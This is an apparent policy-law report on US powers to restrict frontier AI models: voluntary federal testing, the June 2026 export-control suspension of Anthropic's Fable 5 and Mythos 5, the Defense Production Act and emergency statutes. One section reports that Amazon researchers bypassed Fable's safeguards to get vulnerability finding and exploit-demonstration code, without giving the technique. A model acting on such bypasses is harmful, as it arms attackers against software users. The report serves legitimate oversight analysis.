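It is unclear how voluntary the system is in practice. A developer can legally decline government testing, as The Next Web noted when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to it in May. Until then, the testing centre had carried out more than 40 evaluations under agreements with only two companies.

Meta came closest to refusing. By late June it was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal reviews, and the administration was pressing it by email, according to a New York Times report described in The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). Meta did not publicly confirm the exchanges. Its reluctance is consistent with its position on regulation. Zuckerberg had reportedly lobbied against the May draft, and Meta belongs to an alliance with Nvidia and Microsoft that opposes early restrictions on open-weight models.

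Meta stayed in contact with the administration while it held out. It attended the 4 August meeting, and on 30 September it joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. These differ from giving the government a model before release, so signing does not show that Meta agreed to pre-release reviews.

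Meta's case is also an imperfect test, because the company was resisting a standing arrangement, not a request to hold back a particular model that officials thought dangerous. No developer is publicly known to have refused such a request. OpenAI complained about the one it received but complied, and Anthropic's models came off the market under a binding order. Until a developer refuses, the strength of an informal request depends mostly on what companies believe the government would do next.

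## Export controls and the 18-day withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night, and the controls lasted 18 days. Congress wrote the export laws for goods, software and technical information that pass from one person to another, but users of the two models reached them over the internet and never received a copy.

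### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The plans for a machine tool can therefore need an export licence, just as the tool can.

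Some items need a licence because they are on BIS's Commerce Control List, which shows which countries each restriction covers. Others need one because of the buyer or the purpose, for example when the item would go to a foreign military's intelligence service. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications alongside BIS. Exporting without a required licence can lead to fines and prison.

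Sharing technology within the United States can count as an export, known as a deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer on its staff, the regulations treat this as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules, so the company can share the same material with them freely.

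BIS usually changes the rules by publishing a regulation. It can also send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The letter takes effect immediately, and BIS does not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Broader public rules often follow.

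Before June 2026, export controls affected AI mainly through chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule extending them to the weights of some advanced models, but in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in the previous weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks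 a wide range of forbidden help. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

Researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a way around some of the safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House. The government thus learned of the problem from another company, although its own testers had just spent weeks testing the same safeguards.

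Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes this wording from Bloomberg's copy of the letter. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Because it covered foreign persons inside the United States, it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

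Anthropic cut off Americans too, although the letter did not tell it to, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide late that evening, Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

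Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a full shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but Anthropic's practical explanation is credible. A payment card and an internet address are weak evidence of citizenship, and an American business customer may have foreign staff on the same account.

### Two accounts of the danger

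Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible bypass.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller version in public, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a grave weakness, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, he said, so officials reluctantly turned to export controls. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said he hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable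 would then return to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

Anthropic does not mention a request to withdraw Fable in its statements of 12 and 30 June. If Sacks is right, Anthropic is the only developer known to have refused an informal request of this kind, and a binding order followed within three days of the release.

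Anthropic called the order disproportionate and objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over a "narrow potential jailbreak". It argued that the same standard would stop almost every new model from every company. It later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter, writing that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

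Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in this result, but the test is simple enough for others to repeat. It is good evidence that the Amazon report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence of how Fable's safeguards would hold up against the next attempt. Fable was Mythos with safeguards added, so a general failure of those safeguards would have made Mythos's hacking ability public. Anthropic expected that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and an official who saw a bypass three days after launch could reasonably worry about further bypasses. But that worry applies to any capable model that relies on safeguards, and officials offered no public evidence that this technique led to anything worse.

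### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff talked to officials almost every day. On Monday 15 June they met at the Commerce Department, where National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined them, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick held regular calls with the company.

On 26 June Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5 only. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations. Two leading American developers were therefore restricting their strongest models to customers known to the government,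 Anthropic under a binding order and OpenAI at the government's request.

Fable stayed unavailable while Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and Anthropic's system then sends those to an older model. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

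In return, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It also announced that it would give the government earlier and wider access to new models. Lutnick's letter reserves the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

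Anthropic's account of the tests makes the original order harder to understand. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, then called CAISI, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A tester can hold that view and still want one gap closed quickly, but closing it does not obviously require a worldwide ban if the safeguards around it were already that good.

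### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. One, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, requires the commerce secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export" (text at FindLaw). Congress therefore expected that a letter might come before a regulation. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

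The section applies only to technology that the government has identified under subsection (a), which tells the president to set up an interagency process for doing so, with a period for public notice and comment. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, why it could skip the process. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it.

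The dispute is about what "interim" means. Commerce could argue that a stopgap is useless if it must wait for a public consultation. Critics can reply that Congress allowed quick controls only on technologies the government has already identified. The wording favours the critics, because it makes interim controls one way of controlling identified technologies.

The other provision, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military intelligence. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that an item is meant for military-intelligence use in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or certain other countries. Paragraph (b) also lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence because the risk of diversion is unacceptable, even if the company knows of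 no suspicious customer.

In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of a risk some factual basis, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement that covered every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The rule had been about a few hostile governments, but it now also covered people and companies in countries such as Canada and Britain.

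The government could answer that an intelligence service would be unlikely to sign up under its own name and could open an account through almost any country. That is a fair reason to look beyond the named countries, but it is less convincing as a defence of this order, because the same service could use an American front company, and the letter did not require a licence for American customers.

### Is a reply from a hosted model an export?

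Both provisions apply to exports, reexports and transfers of controlled items. If a foreign user's exchange with a hosted model is none of these, neither provision authorized Commerce to restrict it, however serious the danger. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its individual replies, and access to the running model.

Export control law fits model weights best, because a person who has the weights has the technology itself. Giving them to a foreign employee is probably a deemed export. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected almost none of Fable's users. It could also have denied access to some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

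Some replies might also count as "technology," which includes information needed to develop or use controlled items. Detailed instructions for a controlled cyberweapon could qualify, and a user who reads them has clearly received them. This would support a rule against particular outputs, but Lutnick's letter named the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not specify any controlled items that the models' replies would help someone build.

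So the order depended on the broadest theory, that access alone is an export. BIS had taken the opposite position in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules when the provider does not hand over technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found them still on the BIS website at the end of June. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. Someone who asks Fable to summarise a contract sees the summary but learns nothing about the weights or code that produced it.

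Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to cite distillation in response. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which transfers some of the strong model's ability without stealing its weights. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories have done this to its models. On this view, the technology leaks out through the model's answers, so controls on the weights alone do not protect it.

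The regulations already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to recover something like the source, but this is slow and difficult. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. Harvard Law Review argues that access to a model likewise should not count as a deemed export just because the model could be distilled.

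The analogy with object code is imperfect because distillation can be automated, may become cheap, and can produce a model that competes with the original. If Commerce could show that ordinary access lets a rival reproduce most of a model's dangerous abilities, its case would be much stronger than it was for object code. Even then, the evidence would support limits on bulk querying or on accounts that show signs of it. The June order applied equally to a Chinese laboratory and to a lawyer in Toronto who sends 30 questions a day, which is too few to distil a frontier model.

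On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that the 2018 act lets Commerce regulate. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That wording would cover a foreign student in Chicago who uses a server in Virginia, as well as a user in Beijing.

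The bill's supporters were thinking mainly of advanced chips that Chinese firms cannot buy but can rent through the cloud. The bill was still pending in late June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged its passage to close what it called a dangerous loophole. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power today. But courts often give little weight to unpassed bills. Legislators also sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt, and IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says this bill would "clarify" BIS's authority. Still, the bill and BIS's own opinions together make it hard to argue that everyone already understood remote access to be an export.

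Even if the bill passed, Commerce would still have to show that the model is an item under its jurisdiction. IAPS also thinks the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly, so the reach of any final law would depend on which version Congress adopted.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company filed the suit in federal court in Washington on 23 June and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

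Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the order while the case continued. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also invoked the emergency-powers statute that governs many sanctions.

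Legion would have faced a serious obstacle in court because the 2018 act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions for judicial review. The company would probably have had to persuade a judge that Commerce had gone outside the statute altogether or had violated the Constitution. Its point about remote access suited the first argument, since it concerned what the statute covers and did not require a judge to second-guess a security assessment.

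Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped its suit after access returned. No judge decided the question. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Commerce can therefore send a similar letter without a court decision against it. But its legal theory also remains untested, and a developer with enough money at stake may fight it.

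### Speed, precision and proof

The order worked within hours. Commerce did not have to draft a regulation, invite comments or persuade a judge first. BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). State, Defense and Energy officials review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval for an is-informed letter. This speed is an advantage against an attack tool that is spreading quickly. Secrecy can also help, because a public explanation of a bypass might teach it to others.

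Kessler's answer covers only part of the legal problem, because he described how BIS handles is-informed letters in general. Section 4817 has its own interagency process for identifying technologies, and a letter that relies on that section must satisfy its conditions as well as go through the usual routine.

The lack of procedure also meant that few people could check the government's evidence. Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's responsibility. The government published no CAISI assessment supporting the order, and the only CAISI view on record is the favourable one that Anthropic reported.

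This silence raised suspicion about the government's motive. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein also cited reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. But officials negotiated daily, lifted the controls once Anthropic had added a safeguard, and asked OpenAI to restrict its own model in the same month. These facts fit a real security concern at least as well as a grudge. A short public statement of the evidence that left out the bypass would have helped outsiders judge which motive was more likely.

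The order was also badly matched to the danger. Officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, which an American criminal could use as easily as a foreign spy, but the order restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check citizenship, it could have complied fully while leaving Fable open to every American, with the bypass still working. The order also took Mythos away from foreign partners and staff who were using it to defend systems, although the reported bypass concerned Fable.

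The list attached to the letter of 26 June was more precise because it restored access for selected defenders by name, but it took two weeks to arrive. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials are left with emergency controls and private pressure because they lack a standard way to evaluate models and proportionate remedies. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control based on technical features, so that every developer would know which models cause concern. This would be slower than a letter but would treat comparable models alike.

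According to S&P Global, Kessler warned developers that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they bypass the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. The June withdrawal gives them good reason to believe him. But the export controls cut off American users only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign ones. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could keep selling to Americans, and its American staff could keep using the model internally. To stop that, the government would need a law that covers domestic sales and use.

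## The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act gives the president power over what American companies do at home, which the export laws do not cover. Congress passed it in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the armed forces could get metal and weapons ahead of civilian buyers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from July 2024, lists the act among the most promising existing laws for overseeing frontier models.

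The Act gives the government less power than is commonly believed. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, warns in CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* against the common idea that it lets the government nationalise industry. Congress let four of the Act's seven original titles (parts) expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. One of them had allowed the government to requisition property. Of the three that remain, Title I covers priority contracts and allocation, Title III covers investment, and Title VII includes the power to demand information.

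All three serve the "national defense". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) quotes the legal definition, which includes homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". A model that can attack banks or power grids easily fits this definition. A model that could help someone make a pathogen fits less directly, through the reference to emergency preparedness, though presidents of both parties used the Act against COVID-19. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that the definition keeps expanding and that the Act has become a general tool of economic intervention.

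### Demanding test results

Title VII lets the president obtain information from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to report on their training, their safety tests and how they protected the weights. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies affected. The reports were due to start in early 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

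In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalized it when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and no court had ruled on whether Title VII allowed the reporting requirement.

Critics thought the Act's power to collect information did not extend to standing safety reports. That power exists to help the government administer a law about industrial supply, and such reports are very different from a count of factories. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argued that investment becomes riskier when a president alone can extend the Act to new technologies, and proposed that new interpretations require approval from Congress. Biden's order justified the reports on supply grounds, as a way to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available for national defence.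 That argument is reasonable for models that an agency relies on, but less convincing for a model the government has no plans to use.

Trump's revocation ended the reporting requirement but did not change the statute, so a president could still demand the test results for a single model. In the Astra case, officials could have required OpenAI to hand over its internal report on its safeguards, which the public system card only summarised. The Act keeps such information confidential in most cases, so a company could not easily refuse by arguing that publication would help attackers. The maximum fine for refusing is only $10,000, although the statute also allows up to a year in prison.

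### First call on a model

Under Title I, the president can order that contracts he considers necessary for national defence "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order". Contracting officials call these rated orders. Agencies use them regularly, including for software (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). After a warning, the government could use a rated order to buy access to a model for its own cyber defenders or for a group of hospitals, and the developer would have to serve them first.

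A rated order for access to a model works best once the developer is selling the model. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless Commerce directs otherwise. A developer could say that it does not supply a model it has not yet released. The government's legal case would therefore be weakest in the weeks before release, when early access is most useful.

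Title I also lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by any company he finds capable of performing them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security interpret this power to cover products that a company does not normally make. Rozenshtein reports Baker's objection that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to include such products.

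### Diverting computing capacity

The president may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government used this power in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper, and in the pandemic to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits to domestic production. Apart from the pandemic, it has barely used the power since the 1950s.

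The Act's references to facilities and services seem to cover computing capacity, since a data centre is a facility and cloud computing is a service. Developers rent much of their capacity from cloud companies. The government could order a cloud company to reassign some of the machines a developer had booked for training to defenders searching for software flaws. This would delay the developer's next model, although the order would not mention it.

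Officials would need a real use for the computing capacity they took. If they took far more than the defenders could use, the developer could credibly argue that the defence need was a pretext for slowing its training. No government has tried this with an AI developer. The order would also apply to a cloud company that had done nothing to cause concern.

### Could the Act forbid a release?

An article in Lawfare, a national security law journal, examined whether a president could make the vetting of models compulsory. It considered three statutes and quickly dismissed all but the Defense Production Act. It found the question hard to answer until the administration explained its view of the law.

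The argument that the Act could be used to restrict a model's release starts from the allocation power. The statute lets the president allocate "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary. Rationing copper meant denying it to some manufacturers. Commerce's regulations say that an allocation order can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or bar it from using certain services or facilities. On this reading, the president could allocate all of a new model's service to vetted defenders for a month, leaving none for the public. This would be a compulsory version of the limited preview of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI accepted in June 2026. The president might also require a particular mitigation as a condition of sale.

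The opposing argument is that Congress wrote the Act to help the government obtain things. Denying copper to a toymaker left more for tanks, but any number of people can use the same model, so keeping it from the public does not leave defenders with more of it. Title I also lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" and that the defence need cannot be met otherwise without serious disruption to that market. Officials who wanted to use this power to keep a model from the public would therefore have to argue that the model was scarce.

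The government could reply that a hosted model is a service and that this restriction applies only to materials. But Commerce's own policy reserves allocation for cases where supply falls short of defence needs, or where priority orders would badly disrupt the economy. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are also sceptical when agencies find vast powers in ambiguous text. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently relied on this doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

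The narrower reading is better for an outright ban, because an order withdrawing a model from everyone, including defenders, would produce nothing for national defence. A temporary order to serve defenders first is easier to justify when a developer lacks the computing power to serve everybody, which is common with new models. But the order's legal basis would be the shortage, so the order would have to end when the shortage did, even if the model was still dangerous.

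### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

When the Trump administration made its main threat to use the Act against an AI company, it was trying to loosen the restrictions on a model. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to change all its AI contracts within 180 days to allow "any lawful use".

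On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until Friday evening to agree. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would otherwise either cut ties and declare the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Act to make it tailor its model to military needs.

The Pentagon's reason was that a supplier's exceptions get in the way of military operations. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official said, according to *Pete Hegseth tells Anthropic to fall in line with DoD desires*. The official added that the dispute had nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons. Amodei replied on 26 February that, as far as Anthropic knew, its two exceptions had "not been a barrier" to the armed forces' use of its models, DW reported.

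The legal answer depends on what the Pentagon was demanding, which it did not spell out. It may have wanted the existing Claude without the contract terms. The government could then argue that it was ordering the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could argue that the limits were part of the product. Commerce's regulations let a company refuse a buyer who will not accept its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", again unless Commerce directs otherwise. This helps Anthropic against a priority order, but the broad wording about conditions helps the government if it uses allocation instead. Rozenshtein thinks that wording arguably tilts the question in the government's favour.

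A demand to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because it looks like an order for a new product. The government could argue that the Act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York refused to order. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute that fills gaps in court procedure. The government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows compulsion.

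These arguments also apply to orders meant to make a model safer. If officials used Title I to order a developer to add a safeguard, the developer could object, as Anthropic might have, that they were asking for a product it does not make. An order to add a filter on users' requests would have a better chance of being upheld than an order to retrain the model, because a filter is a smaller change. But if a court let the government dictate safeguards under the Act, a later administration could more easily have them removed.

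Rozenshtein also saw a contradiction in calling Anthropic a supply chain risk while claiming that its technology was essential. The Pentagon could answer that it needed Claude at the time and that the risk lay in depending on a supplier with a veto. Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim issued a statement accusing the administration of using the Act to "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). They warned that the threat would destroy the law's bipartisan support.

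The administration never publicly issued an order under the Act and pursued the supply-chain designation instead. Baker has written that the availability of a power is sometimes enough to get a result through consultation. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, but Anthropic kept its exceptions despite the threat to use the Act.

### Paying for defences and allowing agreements

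Title III lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production. After a warning, it could pay for vaccine manufacturing or more secure data centres. The main incentives need an act of Congress if they exceed $50 million, but presidents regularly waive that requirement, as Trump did for energy projects in April 2026.

In July 2025 the rare-earths company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock under Title III and was in line to become its largest shareholder. A stake in an AI developer might give officials some influence over its model releases. But the developer would have to agree to sell, and $400 million would have bought only about a tenth of one percent of Anthropic at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. The Congressional Research Service also notes that Title III does not explicitly authorise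 equity investments.

Title VII could also help delay a release if the companies are willing. Competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, but Title VII lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The president must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". Trump made that finding on 11 June 2026 over munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

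Under such an agreement, the leading developers could promise to withhold any model above a danger threshold until its safeguards passed an agreed test. This would partly answer Anthropic's argument that a developer who stops alone only lets less careful rivals take the lead. The objection that the Act is about obtaining production is also weaker here, because the statute allows agreements that help provide for the national defence generally. But joining is voluntary, and Chinese developers would almost certainly decline.

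### An Act about to expire

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times. Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law moved the expiry date from 30 September 2026 to 11 December and changed nothing else in the Act (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and it took effect in early September. Congress had still not agreed on a replacement on 25 November, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), so in early December most of the Act was days from expiring unless Congress extended it again.

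If the Act lapsed, as it last did in October and November 2025, a government that had just received a warning would have fewer powers to respond. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explained that agencies cannot sign new rated contracts during a lapse, although they can arguably place rated orders under existing ones. The power to demand test results would lapse too. The section on voluntary agreements is one of four that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

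A House committee voted 41–0 in April for H.R. 7688, a rewrite of the Act that would extend it to 2031 and raise the fine for withholding information to $100,000. The bill would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, so the president would have to declare an emergency before issuing a priority order in response to a company's warning. A related amendment to the annual defence bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would cap control of civilian distribution at one year, with a possible 180-day extension. By mid-August no senator had introduced a matching version of H.R. 7688.

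## Emergency powers

With the Defense Production Act days from expiring, a president who learned that a model was dangerous might consider declaring a national emergency. On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI "a national emergency" in a speech on the Senate floor. As Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, the speech changed no law, because only the president can formally declare an emergency. A president's declaration does little by itself, because it only activates powers that Congress has written into other statutes, few of which concern software.

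### Declaring an emergency

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president signs a declaration, sends it to Congress immediately, publishes it in the Federal Register and names the statutes it will activate. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, count 117 statutes that depend on the 1976 Act. The president needs no one else's agreement, and the Act does not define an emergency. Trump used the procedure on 26 August 2026 to protect the electricity grid, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026).

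A national emergency declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end one sooner with a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, so opponents usually need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. By January 2024, no emergency under the National Emergencies Act had ended without the president's agreement. Emergencies that rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute used most often, last about nine years on average, although a 1977 House report called emergencies "rare and brief". The first of these, which President Carter declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force.

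Two other laws cover disasters and public health emergencies. They mainly release money, staff and medical supplies, which would help after an attack or an outbreak but would not restrict a model.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The most popular statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions. The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Violators face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, far more than under the Defense Production Act.

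A warning about hacking could probably satisfy the first condition. Small Wars Journal (2026) recounts Anthropic's finding in September 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A president could argue that such groups would do more damage with a stronger model. The argument is weaker if the danger is that an American company loses control of its model, because that threat originates in the United States.

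The second condition limits what the president can do about the threat. A foreign subscriber has a contract with the developer, so the president could probably forbid the developer to serve that subscriber. Harvard Law Review notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Because IEEPA covers transactions as well as exports, it avoids much of the dispute over the June controls on Anthropic. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a president could require developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad.

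IEEPA is harder to apply to a sale by an American developer to an American customer. The Senate report on the 1977 bill said it would not grant authority to "regulate purely domestic economic transactions". Officials might argue that a developer's foreign investors, such as the Japanese group SoftBank in OpenAI, have an interest in everything the company owns. But most large American companies have foreign shareholders, so this reading would remove nearly all of the limit that Congress set. An IEEPA order would more likely work as the June controls did, by cutting off foreigners directly and Americans only if the developer could not tell the two groups apart.

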